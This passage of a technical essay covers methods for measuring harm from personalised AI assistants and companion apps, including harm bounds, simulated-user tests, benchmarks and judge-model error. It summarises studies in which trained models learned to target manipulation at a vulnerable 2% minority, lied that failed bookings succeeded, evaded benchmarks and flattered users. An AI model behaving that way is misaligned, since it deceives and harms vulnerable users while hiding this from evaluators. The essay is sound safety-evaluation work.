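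A trial can estimate $p_1$ and $p_0$, but it cannot separate $h$ from $c$. Since $b$ cannot be negative, $h$ is at least $p_1 - p_0$, and it is also at least 0. The harmed users are all among those who become lonely under the new regime, so $h$ is at most $p_1$. They are also all among those who would have escaped loneliness under the old regime, so $h$ is at most $1 - p_0$. Together,

$$\max(0,\, p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min(p_1,\, 1 - p_0).$$

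If 10% of users become lonely under each regime, the average effect is zero, yet the new regime may have harmed anywhere from 0 to 10% of users. It harms no one if the same people become lonely under both regimes, and 10% if an entirely different group becomes lonely under the new one. In an app with a million users, that 10% is 100,000 people.

There is an exception when one regime gives everyone the same outcome. The table above can show an exact figure of 5% because every user scores 0 under a neutral opening followed by holding back, so anyone who scores below 0 under another regime must be worse off. Real wellbeing differs between users under any regime, so evaluators can't count on this.

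Covariates, meaning facts recorded about users beforehand, can narrow the range. The evaluator calculates the bounds within each group and averages them by group size:

$$E[\max(0,\, p_1(X) - p_0(X))] \;\le\; h \;\le\; E[\min(p_1(X),\, 1 - p_0(X))].$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two overall rates of 10% break down as follows.

| Group | Share of users | Lonely, old regime | Lonely, new regime | Harmed, at least | Harmed, at most |
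|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 10% | 55% | 82% | 27% | 45% |
| Others | 90% | 5% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2.7% | 6.3% |

The lower bound rises because improvement among other users no longer cancels out the harm to isolated ones. The upper bound falls because 55% of isolated users would have been severely lonely anyway, so the new regime can harm at most 45% of them. Kallus shows that these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. A trial with more people would estimate the bounds more precisely, but bringing them closer together requires better information about each person.

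Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on help for unemployed people, where the outcome was whether they found work within six months. Switching from private to public job counselling had a slightly positive average effect. The lower bound on the fraction harmed was zero without covariates (information recorded about people beforehand), but above zero with them, even after allowing for sampling error. The covariates predicted outcomes only weakly, but they were enough to show that the switch would prevent some people from finding work within six months.

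Another way to narrow the range is to assume something about how a person's two potential outcomes are related. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, argue that a positive correlation is usually plausible in medicine, since a patient's underlying health affects the outcome under either treatment. If $\rho$ is the correlation, their result for a bad outcome is

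$$h = p_1(1 - p_0) - \rho \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)\,p_1(1-p_1)}.$$

With both rates at 10%, this gives $h = 0.09 - 0.09\rho$. Assuming that $\rho$ is not negative lowers the maximum only from 10% to 9%, while assuming that it is at least 0.5 lowers the maximum to 4.5%. But adaptive systems may break this stronger assumption in the cases that matter most. In the companion example, among people whose use rose, isolated people gain the most from a warm opening followed by holding back and lose the most if deepening follows instead. An evaluator who assumed that the same people do well under both regimes would therefore understate how many could be harmed.

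### Bad outcomes and harm caused by the system

A bad outcome is a harm caused by the system only if the user would have avoided it under the alternative. A companion app that attracts lonely people will have many lonely users even if it helps every one of them, so counting bad outcomes tends to overstate the harm. Comparing the overall rates of bad outcomes under the system and the alternative can understate it, because the people the system helps offset the people it hurts.

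Doctors often report the *number needed to harm*, the number of people who must receive a treatment for one extra bad outcome to occur, which is $1/(p_1 - p_0)$. If the bad outcome is a loss of 5 points, the figure for a warm opening followed by deepening is 1/0.05, or 20. The measure is easy to understand and requires only the two rates, but despite its name it is a net figure. In the loneliness example, it is infinite for users as a whole and about 4 for isolated users. Like a regime's value, it should be reported with a date, because it changes with the length of follow-up.

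Some people would do badly under every available regime. Measuring their share helps to show whether the company should choose better among its existing options or find new ones. *As Good as it Gets* (Shahn, 2026) derives bounds on this share for treatments with several stages. In its example, patients first receive treatment A or B and then, after a check on their early response, C or D. Among early responders to A, 32% would recover with C and 4% with D. The share who could recover with the right choice is therefore 32% if the 4% are all among the 32%, and 36% if none of them are. Working backwards through both stages in this way, Shahn finds that between 21% and 29.6% of patients would recover under at least one regime, so at least 70% would not recover under any.

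For assistants, the answer depends on which alternatives the evaluator includes. Having a companion app may harm people who do badly under every version of it, even though the choice between versions does not. To detect that harm, the comparison should include going without the app. Shahn also warns that the bounds can become too wide to be useful as the number of decisions grows, which is another reason to study only a few.

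Counting the people harmed has a further drawback when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, rank six possible outcomes of tuberculosis, from death (1) to a full cure without side-effects (6), and compare three imaginary options:

- Without treatment, one patient in six dies (1) and the others keep a latent infection (4).
- With strong antibiotics, half develop extensively drug-resistant disease (2) and half recover with side-effects (5).
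- With weak antibiotics, five in six develop a less resistant form (3) and one in six recovers fully (6).

Strong antibiotics make at least half of patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics make at least half better off than strong ones would. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A company that compares each new version of its assistant only with the last one could likewise approve every change and end up with a product that is worse for most users than the original. It should keep an early version, or a version without memory, as a permanent comparison.

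Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define harm as a lower expected utility, where utility is a number for how good each outcome is. This definition always ranks options consistently and accounts for the size of each loss, but somebody has to choose the numbers. In the companion example, a warm opening followed by deepening comes out worse than a neutral opening followed by holding back only if a point lost counts more than 2.7 times as much as a point gained. Reporting this break-even figure lets readers decide for themselves how much more losses should count. Tail risk and the bounds on the fraction harmed should appear beside the figure, because a single utility score can still hide which users lose when others gain.

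### Harm that happens along the way

All these measures can miss suffering that is over by the time the study ends. Imagine two users who begin and end a 12-week study with a wellbeing score of 60, on a scale where a score under 50 suggests depression. One stays at 60 throughout and the other spends six weeks at 40. Both have a change score of 0. If $W_{it}$ is the score of user $i$ in week $t$, two simple path measures tell them apart:

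$$T_i = \sum_t \mathbf{1}[W_{it} < c], \qquad D_i = \sum_t \max(c - W_{it},\, 0).$$

$T_i$ counts the weeks spent below a threshold $c$, and $D_i$ also reflects how far below it the person was. With $c = 50$, the first user scores 0 on both measures, while the second has $T_i = 6$ and $D_i = 60$. These measures require frequent surveys, which people skip, perhaps most often in their worst weeks. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, since someone who stays at 51 all year never counts. The mean number of weeks below the threshold may fall while a few users spend much longer there, so the mean among the worst 5% of users is worth reporting for this measure too.

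A different approach sorts whole trajectories into classes, such as "stable", "improving" and "steadily declining". The usual model treats each user's series of scores $w_i$ as coming from one of $K$ typical patterns,

$$p(w_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k f_k(w_i),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of users in class $k$ and $f_k$ describes the scores in that class. This can reveal a declining minority that nobody thought to define in advance. It needs several measurements of many users, and the analyst has to choose $K$. If $K$ is too small, a class containing 3% of users may disappear into a larger one. The software will also produce classes when people really vary along a continuum. Class membership depends on how a person fared under the regime, so the fair comparison is between the shares of users in each class under the two regimes, not between outcomes within a class.

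Mitchell and colleagues propose treating the chatbot as an intervention and measuring its effects on people with established psychological questionnaires. Suitable scales exist for loneliness, wellbeing, mental workload and personal values, and newer ones cover compulsive chatbot use, emotional attachment and dependence. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest turning a user's conversations into a series of measurements over time and looking for inflection points, where a decline begins to accelerate. Clinical researchers model some mental disorders as loops of symptoms that reinforce one another, and a sudden acceleration may be a warning that a person is entering such a loop. This is a research proposal, and weekly scores are noisy, so many apparent inflection points would probably be false alarms.

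Mitchell and colleagues regard a language model's estimates of questionnaire scores from chats as weak approximations unless researchers validate them for the particular setting. A user who never mentions despair may still feel it, and many of the markers used in such estimates come from research on Western populations. Questionnaires given outside the app also avoid the problem that people confide more in a warm assistant. Chat records are also hard for researchers to get, since companies hold most of the long-term ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend technical privacy protections and consent that people can revise during a study.

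### Outcomes that personalisation distorts

Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect, but a system can raise them while making people's lives worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated its replies 9% higher in quality than did people with a less agreeable chatbot. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 10% lower. Participants reported these intentions right after one conversation, so the study does not show whether relationships suffered, but it does show that ratings can rise while a plausible measure of harm gets worse.

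Real usage shows a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, looking for those that might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these effects had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was well below average where the transcript suggested that users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. But it was above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Ratings may therefore reveal only the harms that users notice. The study looked at single conversations and had no ratings for alternative replies, so it does not establish that the risky behaviour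 caused the higher ratings.

A subtler difficulty in longer studies is that the assistant may change the standard by which people judge their lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which people who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral chatbot. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The difference in satisfaction was related to how close the chatbot came to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives did. One possible explanation is that participants' friendships stayed the same while their expectations rose. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, so the trial did not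 test whether personalisation would make the effect larger.

Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem if the assistant also changes what they want. Suppose someone starts using a companion app to practise making friends, and six months later prefers the app to friends. The app has succeeded by the later preference but failed by the earlier one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that the right objective depends on what welfare means for a person who changes, and on which changes of preference are legitimate. It also notes that standard reinforcement learning can give a system an incentive to influence the feedback it receives. Evaluators can't settle these philosophical questions, but they can ask users about their goals at the start and report later results against both those goals and the current ones. They can also measure things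 that depend less on the user's changing standards, such as sleep, debts and contact with friends.

The evaluator must then weigh several outcomes. A weighted total is simple, but experts often struggle to choose the weights or foresee their effect, as Duke, Laber and colleagues (2024) explain in *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes*. They instead rank the outcomes by importance and set a margin for each, below which a difference does not matter. The evaluator keeps every regime that comes within the margin of the best on the first outcome, then applies the second outcome to those that remain, and so on. If none of the remaining regimes is close to the best on the next outcome, the evaluator picks the one that comes closest. A companion app's evaluator might put suicidal thoughts first, loneliness second and satisfaction last, so that no gain in satisfaction could make up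 for a meaningful rise in suicidal thoughts. Duke and colleagues still compare means, though among people with similar starting characteristics. Replacing the mean with tail risk for the most serious outcomes would better protect the minority who fare worst.

### Choosing subgroups in advance

A sceptical product manager could object that an evaluator who divides users into enough groups will almost always find one that appears to be harmed. If an evaluator tests 20 unrelated groups at the usual 5% significance level and the new regime affects none of them, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. With 100 groups, it is over 99%.

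Evaluators usually guard against false alarms by listing a few groups before seeing any outcomes. For each group, they write down the reason for including it, how they will measure membership, and how large a loss would count as harm. The list for a companion app should include isolated people, because deepening a relationship could plausibly affect them differently. The evaluator can then divide a 5% significance level by the number of groups, so that each of 20 tests uses 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Groups noticed later are still worth reporting, but as suggestions to test on new users.

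Stricter tests also make real harm easier to miss. Suppose wellbeing scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points for reasons unrelated to the assistant. A trial comparing two regimes then needs about 500 isolated users to have an 80% chance of detecting their average loss of 2.5 points. Finding that many through random recruitment takes about 5,000 people in total, and correcting for 20 groups raises the total to about 9,600. A short list of groups is therefore much better than a long one with a severe correction, and deliberately recruiting more isolated people is better still.

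A short list of groups can leave out the one that matters, and harm may not be confined to people who seem vulnerable. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy barely changed after accounting for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. Evaluations should therefore report tail measures as well as results for the chosen groups. Kallus developed a way to estimate the average effect on the worst-affected fraction of users, using effects predicted from everything recorded about them beforehand. It gives one figure for each fraction instead of a separate test for every group. Picking out the people with the worst predictions would exaggerate the harm, because some of those predictions are bad by chance. His method corrects for this, and still gives a valid bound in large samples when the predictions are wrong, provided that the other parts of the estimate are sound. An analyst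 can then look for what people in the worst-affected group have in common.

Another version of the objection is that almost any change to a popular product will make somebody worse off, and statistical safeguards do not answer it. A rule against harming anyone would block almost every release, including those that fix earlier harms. The evaluator has to consider how many people lose, how much they lose, and whether the company could avoid it. In the companion example, the company could avoid all the losses by having the app open warmly with everyone but later deepen the relationship only with users who are not isolated. This would also raise the average gain from 0.425 to 0.725. The company would never discover this approach if it looked only at the overall mean. But the app would have to know who is isolated, and some users may not want it to.

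## Testing with simulated users before real people are exposed

A trial large enough to detect the companion app's harm would also harm some participants. With 5,000 people split between a safer regime and a warm opening followed by deepening, about 125 isolated users would each lose 5 points. An evaluator can find many failures earlier by running the system on simulated users, usually language models instructed to play a person with a given history and problems. This is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk, but the simulated user's reactions are only another model's prediction of how a person would react.

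### Building the test

The evaluator first lists the types of user who might fare differently, such as isolated people, teenagers, people with eating disorders, and people with no particular vulnerability. Drawing simulated users at random from the whole population is a slow way to test the rare types. If a type makes up a share $q$ of users, the chance that $n$ random draws miss it completely is $(1-q)^n$. A 95% chance of meeting at least one member therefore requires

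$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

If a type makes up 2% of users, the evaluator needs 149 randomly drawn users for a 95% chance of including at least one of that type. Even then, there may be only one, and the system may treat that user well. If the system harms this type in 30% of conversations, only 0.6% of randomly drawn conversations show the harm, and the evaluator needs 498 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If all the simulated users belong to the type, nine conversations are enough for the same chance.

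It is better to over-sample rare user types, for example by simulating 200 users of each. To estimate the mean for the whole population, the evaluator weights each type's mean, $\bar Y_g$, by its share of real users, $q_g$, which gives $\hat V = \sum_g q_g \bar Y_g$. The shares have to come from surveys or company records, because the simulation contains no information about them.

The system then needs time to build up its memory. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), which tests how accurately assistants remember, offers a useful pattern. Its software generates sessions of about 16 turns, spread over weeks or months, in which facts about the user appear, change and expire. Some sessions are casual chats that add nothing to memory. For a safety test, the product's own software should write the memories, since how it selects what to keep is part of the regime. The evaluator also has to move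 the product's clock forward, or an app that checks for increased use in week four will never run that check.

Scoring should cover the whole simulated period, using measures such as the number of weeks a user spends below a threshold and the mean score among the worst-off users. The most informative comparisons use matched pairs of simulated users who differ only in one trait (isolated or not) or only in their history (six weeks of memory or none). Each pair needs several runs because the replies vary by chance.

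The evaluator should also repeat the test with different sets of simulated people. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) simulated students who consulted an AI over 50 days. In one class, a chatbot that focused on solutions appeared to leave students happier and more self-reliant than having no AI. Across ten simulated classes, however, the difference between having this chatbot and having no AI reversed direction in two to five classes, depending on the measure.

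### A model that learned to target 2% of users

The best-known reason to look for rare types of user comes from a training experiment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns from training on users' thumbs-up ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the team used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation to shift the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

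There were four environments:

- Therapy talk: the user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewards encouragement.
- Booking: the user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error.
- Advice on actions: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards.
- Political questions: the user rewards agreement.

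When every user gave such ratings, harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence, left out the risks of harmful actions, and agreed with extreme political views. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

In a second version of therapy talk, only a small minority of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied independence. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, two users whose descriptions differed only in these traits got opposite advice. The model also targeted the minority when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

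Williams and colleagues then ran two standard benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity. Scores often did not change, even for models trained only on users who rewarded harm. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model. This is expected, because benchmark prompts don't contain the personal details that trigger the behaviour.

Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations but improved benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some environments, but in the booking environment the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

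The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often it happens in products. The conversations contained only one or two replies, and the prompt included the user's traits from the start, so the model learned to respond to a description of a vulnerable person, not to discover a vulnerability over several weeks. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. The models were also small. Harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models too, but the largest of those had 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). All the models tested are now more than two years old.

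Later work makes the concern more realistic. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "love" reactions from real users of the Meta AI chatbot, together with a separate reward model that penalises harmful replies. Only about 0.1% of messages received a reaction, so a small group of users can have a large influence. If 2% of users reacted ten times as often as everyone else, they would supply 17% of the reactions.

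*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model can gradually become misaligned even when it is repeatedly updated on harmless feedback. Its simulated users gave brief praise or stated ordinary preferences, such as wanting clear explanations, and they accepted refusals. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, report misalignment in models that compete for audiences. However, the evidence that a model can learn to single out a small minority still comes from simulated users.

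### Adding a profile or a memory to the test

Several recent benchmarks give a model the same request on behalf of different users. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) introduced U-SafeBench, which uses 157 user profiles, mostly medical conditions and criminal records. It pairs 1,507 requests with users for whom the researchers judged the answer dangerous, such as a question about sleeping-pill doses from someone with depression. Another 429 pairs match requests of the same kind with a user who has an ordinary profile, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record. The 18 models tested refused an average of only 18.6% of the dangerous requests.

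The refusals for ordinary users, which follow from the published helpfulness scores, put this figure in context.

| Model | Refused for users at risk | Refused for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 17.2% | 38.0% |
| Mean of all 18 | 18.6% | 18.4% |

On average, information about the user's condition made almost no difference to how often a model refused. The two columns cover different numbers of requests, so small gaps mean little, but a system that took vulnerability into account should show a large gap. All these models are old. The benchmark also counts only refusal as safe. One request it labels dangerous comes from a person with depression who wants to buy margarita ingredients. Many people would find a refusal insulting, but a reply that fulfilled the request and asked how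 the person was doing would still fail.

PS-Bench, the benchmark in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, changes the user's history instead. It tests five models on the same harmful questions, with and without memories of harmless earlier conversations, using five memory systems with each model. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the questions without memory and 24.5% to 29.3% with it. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 9% to between 21% and 31%. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose least, from 23% to between 27% and 30%. The paper's reported increases of 16% to 244% are relative to each model's rate without memory, which makes the rise look largest for the models that were safest without it.

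The team also added conversations about a single theme, such as loneliness or money trouble. With GPT-4o, harmful answers increased mainly on questions related to that theme. An evaluator who fills the memory with conversations about hiking trips could therefore miss how a history of debt affects financial advice.

Stored opinions can cause a related problem. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a belief a user expressed in an earlier conversation distorts the answer to a later question that doesn't mention it. An evaluator who saw only the current message could not explain such an answer. Pulipaka and colleagues produced their memory-and-question pairs to target particular failures, and human reviewers then checked them for realism. The high failure rates therefore describe difficult cases, not how often everyday conversations go wrong.

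Real conversation histories have similar effects. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without material from these conversations. Adding a memory profile of the user increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

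Some models became more agreeable even when the added conversation was synthetic and unrelated to the user, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing six weeks of memory with an empty account therefore mixes the effect of knowing the user with the effect of a longer prompt. A third simulated user with an equally long but irrelevant history would separate the two effects.

### Scripted users and users who react

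Some tests of long conversations use messages written in advance. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) turned 18 reported cases of chatbots contributing to severe harm, including suicide and psychosis, into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. In each scenario, the user's messages followed the clinical stages of a worsening condition. Four models replied, and a judge model rated 37% of the graded replies as making harm more likely.

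A scripted user sends every system the same messages, which makes the systems easy to compare. But the script makes the user get worse however good the replies are, so the test counts bad replies without showing whether better ones would have changed what happened to the user. Scripted messages can also stop making sense. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed answer such as "that one" is incoherent if the system asks a different question from the one the scriptwriter expected.

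A reactive simulated user responds to what the system said, so it can expose failures that depend on the exchange. *SIM-UT* (2026) used this approach to test medical chatbots on WhatsApp. In one conversation, the chatbot correctly identified an emergency but withdrew its warning after the simulated user played down the symptom without adding any medical information.

The most thorough test of this kind is SIM-VAIL, described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). It combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or emotional dependence, to create 30 user profiles. A simulated user with each profile talked to each of nine chatbots three times, giving 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 10 for concerning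 behaviour. Scores rose as conversations went on, and were much lower for healthy simulated users with the same six aims than for vulnerable ones.

The size of the rise is hard to interpret because the simulated users had instructions to provoke a safety failure, and a conversation ended when they succeeded. Some of the increase may therefore reflect the attacker's persistence more than the ordinary course of a conversation.

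A second experiment compared two branches of the same conversation. The team found the first reply that scored at least 7, replaced it with a safer one in one branch, and continued both. Over the next five turns, replies in the safer branch were about 0.4 points less concerning. This suggests that one reply can affect later ones, but the judge saw the earlier conversation when it scored the later replies, so the bad reply may have led it to rate them as more concerning.

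A few simulations measure changes in the user's own condition. In *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), simulated patients filled in clinical questionnaires on depression, delusions and psychosis before and after talking to popular Character.AI characters, including the Joker and a demon. Scores worsened in more than 34% of simulations. This figure needs a baseline, because a model playing a depressed patient might report more despair after any long conversation about its problems. GPT-4o also filled in the final questionnaire using the chat history, so the result is its estimate of how a patient would feel after such a chat.

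### Tests of companion apps

Tests through a programming interface usually leave out the product's own memory and instructions, a limitation Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge in their tests. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the Replika app itself. Its nine simulated users had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or an "incel" identity (incels are men who blame women for their lack of relationships). Each persona first had 40 getting-to-know-you exchanges with Replika, because companion apps often treat new accounts differently. It then went through risky scenarios of up to 15 turns each.

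A judge model rated 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful, including 26.6% of replies to users with eating disorders and 7.3% of replies to those with anxiety. Most harmful replies were warm. When a user expressed an intention to do something risky, 72% of the replies that supported or mirrored the user were harmful. The overall rate for Character.AI, tested with the same procedure, was 35.7%.

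*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares companion apps with general assistants. The team, most of whom work at a Singapore government agency, simulated six people at two stages of a suicidal crisis, thinking about suicide and planning it. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns with eight products or configurations. The table shows the share of conversations in which a judge model found at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

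| System | Conversations with at least five harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, three characters | 85–92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The effect of the crisis stage varied by system. From the thinking stage to the planning stage, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23% to 10%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average number of harmful instances per conversation rose from 6 to 18. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations, so recognition alone was not enough to prevent harm. Liao and colleagues caution that the judge may be more sensitive to the explicit language of the planning stage.

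Neither study measures the effect of a longer conversation history. Juneja and Lomidze gave every persona the warm-up, so they had no new accounts for comparison. Liao and colleagues varied the severity of the crisis but not the length of the relationship. A simple extension would be to run the same scenarios on new accounts and on accounts with several weeks of conversation, which would come much closer to testing adaptation.

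### Whether simulated users behave like people

Clinicians often find simulated patients convincing. In the SIM-VAIL study, 27 clinicians rated exchanges 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1% clearly artificial. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) built a simulator from 516 psychotherapy cases and modelled how psychological factors affect one another. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees gave it the highest average rating for authenticity of the simulators they tried.

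Such ratings show that the text looks like something a patient might write, but not that a real patient would respond to the chatbot in the same way or be in the same condition a month later. Having the simulated user fill in a questionnaire adds little evidence. All of Juneja and Lomidze's personas scored in the severe or clinical range for their assigned condition, but a model told to play a severely depressed person can be expected to answer that way.

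Direct comparisons with people show that simulated users can give misleading results. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 simulators worked through the same set of 165 practical tasks with an AI system. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and showed too little frustration. They made the system look more successful than it was with people, and gave more positive feedback than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation overestimated performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones, so an evaluator can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

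Simulated users were also worse substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English than for other speakers. A difference between simulated groups may therefore come from the simulator, even if the system treats the real groups alike.

These studies involved short practical tasks, and people may be even harder to simulate over months of emotional conversation. A cooperative simulated user might keep returning to an app that a real person would delete after a week. A better check would be to repeat a completed human experiment with simulated users and see whether they reproduce its result. One candidate could be the three-week trial of a sycophantic chatbot by Ibrahim and colleagues. The evaluator should choose an experiment whose results were not yet public when the simulator's model was trained, because the model might otherwise repeat results from its training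 data.

### How judge models err

Large simulations produce too many replies for people to read, so another model usually scores them. This judge needs the user's profile, as the earlier finding by Kempermann and colleagues showed, and the conversation so far. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues withheld the history so that the judge would assess each turn independently. Without the history, however, a judge cannot distinguish the first reassurance from the twentieth, which may be reinforcing a compulsion.

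A judge's accuracy can be misleading when most replies belong to one class. Juneja and Lomidze's judge agreed with human labels on 86.8% of 250 replies. If about 15% of those replies were harmful, as in the full set, a judge that never flagged anything would have scored about 85%. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of cases, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

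Suppose a share $p$ of replies is harmful, and the judge catches a share $s$ of the harmful replies and correctly clears a share $c$ of the harmless ones. The share it flags is

$$r = sp + (1-c)(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{r + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

If 1% of replies are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them and clears 95% of the rest, it flags 5.85% of all replies, and about 85% of those flags are wrong. The second formula recovers the true 1%, but only if the evaluator knows $s$ and $c$. These have to come from a sample labelled by people, preferably one for each system and type of user, because a judge may flag replies in one system's style less readily than in another's.

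A judge that gives consistent results still needs this check. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a judge that gave identical results in three repeated runs but called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, in 55 of 65 replies that already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether each reply contained a resource, it found one in 54 of those 55. But breaking a judgment into factual questions does not always help. The study's fact-based method raised false crisis alarms in 48% of cases, compared with 28% for the ordinary judge.

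Using several judges may not help either if they share a bias. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judge models were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on the same 50 items. The errors were more balanced in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which compared GPT-4o's ratings with clinicians' ratings. GPT-4o missed a high potential for harm in 4.5% of 1,350 pairs of ratings and wrongly reported one in 3.9%. The 4.5% is a share of all pairs, so GPT-4o missed a larger share of the dangerous ones.

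Human experts are an imperfect standard. Clinicians working on *SAFE-Teen* (2026) concluded that what counts as clinically safe can be quite subjective. In the SIM-VAIL study, the judge's scores correlated at 0.49 with individual clinicians' scores, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. A judge can therefore be as reliable as one clinician and still leave considerable doubt about any particular reply. Liao and colleagues had six experts review the definitions in their scoring guide, which supports the choice of categories but doesn't show that the judge applies them correctly.

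### What an evaluator can conclude

Simulation is better at showing what the system does than what happens to the user. Evaluators can give the system the same history many times to estimate how likely each action is, but the simulator generates the effects of those actions on the user. A test of the companion app could show that it deepens the relationship with isolated users after a warm opening. It would show their loss of 5 points only if the persona's author had assumed something similar or the model playing the user happened to predict it. Fitting a simulator to logged data can bring it closer to real users, but its responses in situations missing from the logs are still guesses.

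A failure in a simulated test is stronger evidence than a pass. If an app encourages a simulated user with an eating disorder to skip meals, the company knows that its product can produce this harmful reply, and it can fix the problem without first estimating how many people would receive one like it. A pass applies only to the types of user, user histories and app version tested. Finding no failures among 149 simulated users puts an upper limit on the failure rate among similar simulated users, but not among the app's customers.

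If the simulation finds no problems, that can justify a small, closely monitored trial with real people, but not a general release. The evaluator should repeat the simulation whenever the company changes the model, the system prompt or the memory software. Each round should include some new users and scenarios, since developers may otherwise tune the system to pass the old ones.

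## Comparing personalised and fixed systems in randomised trials

The simplest trial with real people randomises each of them once. Half get the adapting system, half get a fixed version, and the evaluator compares their outcomes some weeks later. Let $Z = 1$ if chance assigns a person to the adapting system and $Z = 0$ otherwise. The two groups then differ at the start only by luck, so

$$E[Y \mid Z = 1] - E[Y \mid Z = 0] = V(\text{adapting}) - V(\text{fixed}).$$

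When people are randomly assigned to a personalised or a fixed system, the difference in outcomes between the groups includes every effect of that assignment, such as different notes, different replies and new habits. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to model how the system picks its replies or how people react to them.

The evaluator has to randomise people rather than sessions, because memories from one session affect the next. The evaluator also has to analyse everyone in their assigned group, even those who hardly use the system, which trialists call *intention-to-treat* analysis. Dropping light users from both groups would spoil the comparison, because the adapting system may have put off different kinds of people than the fixed one did.

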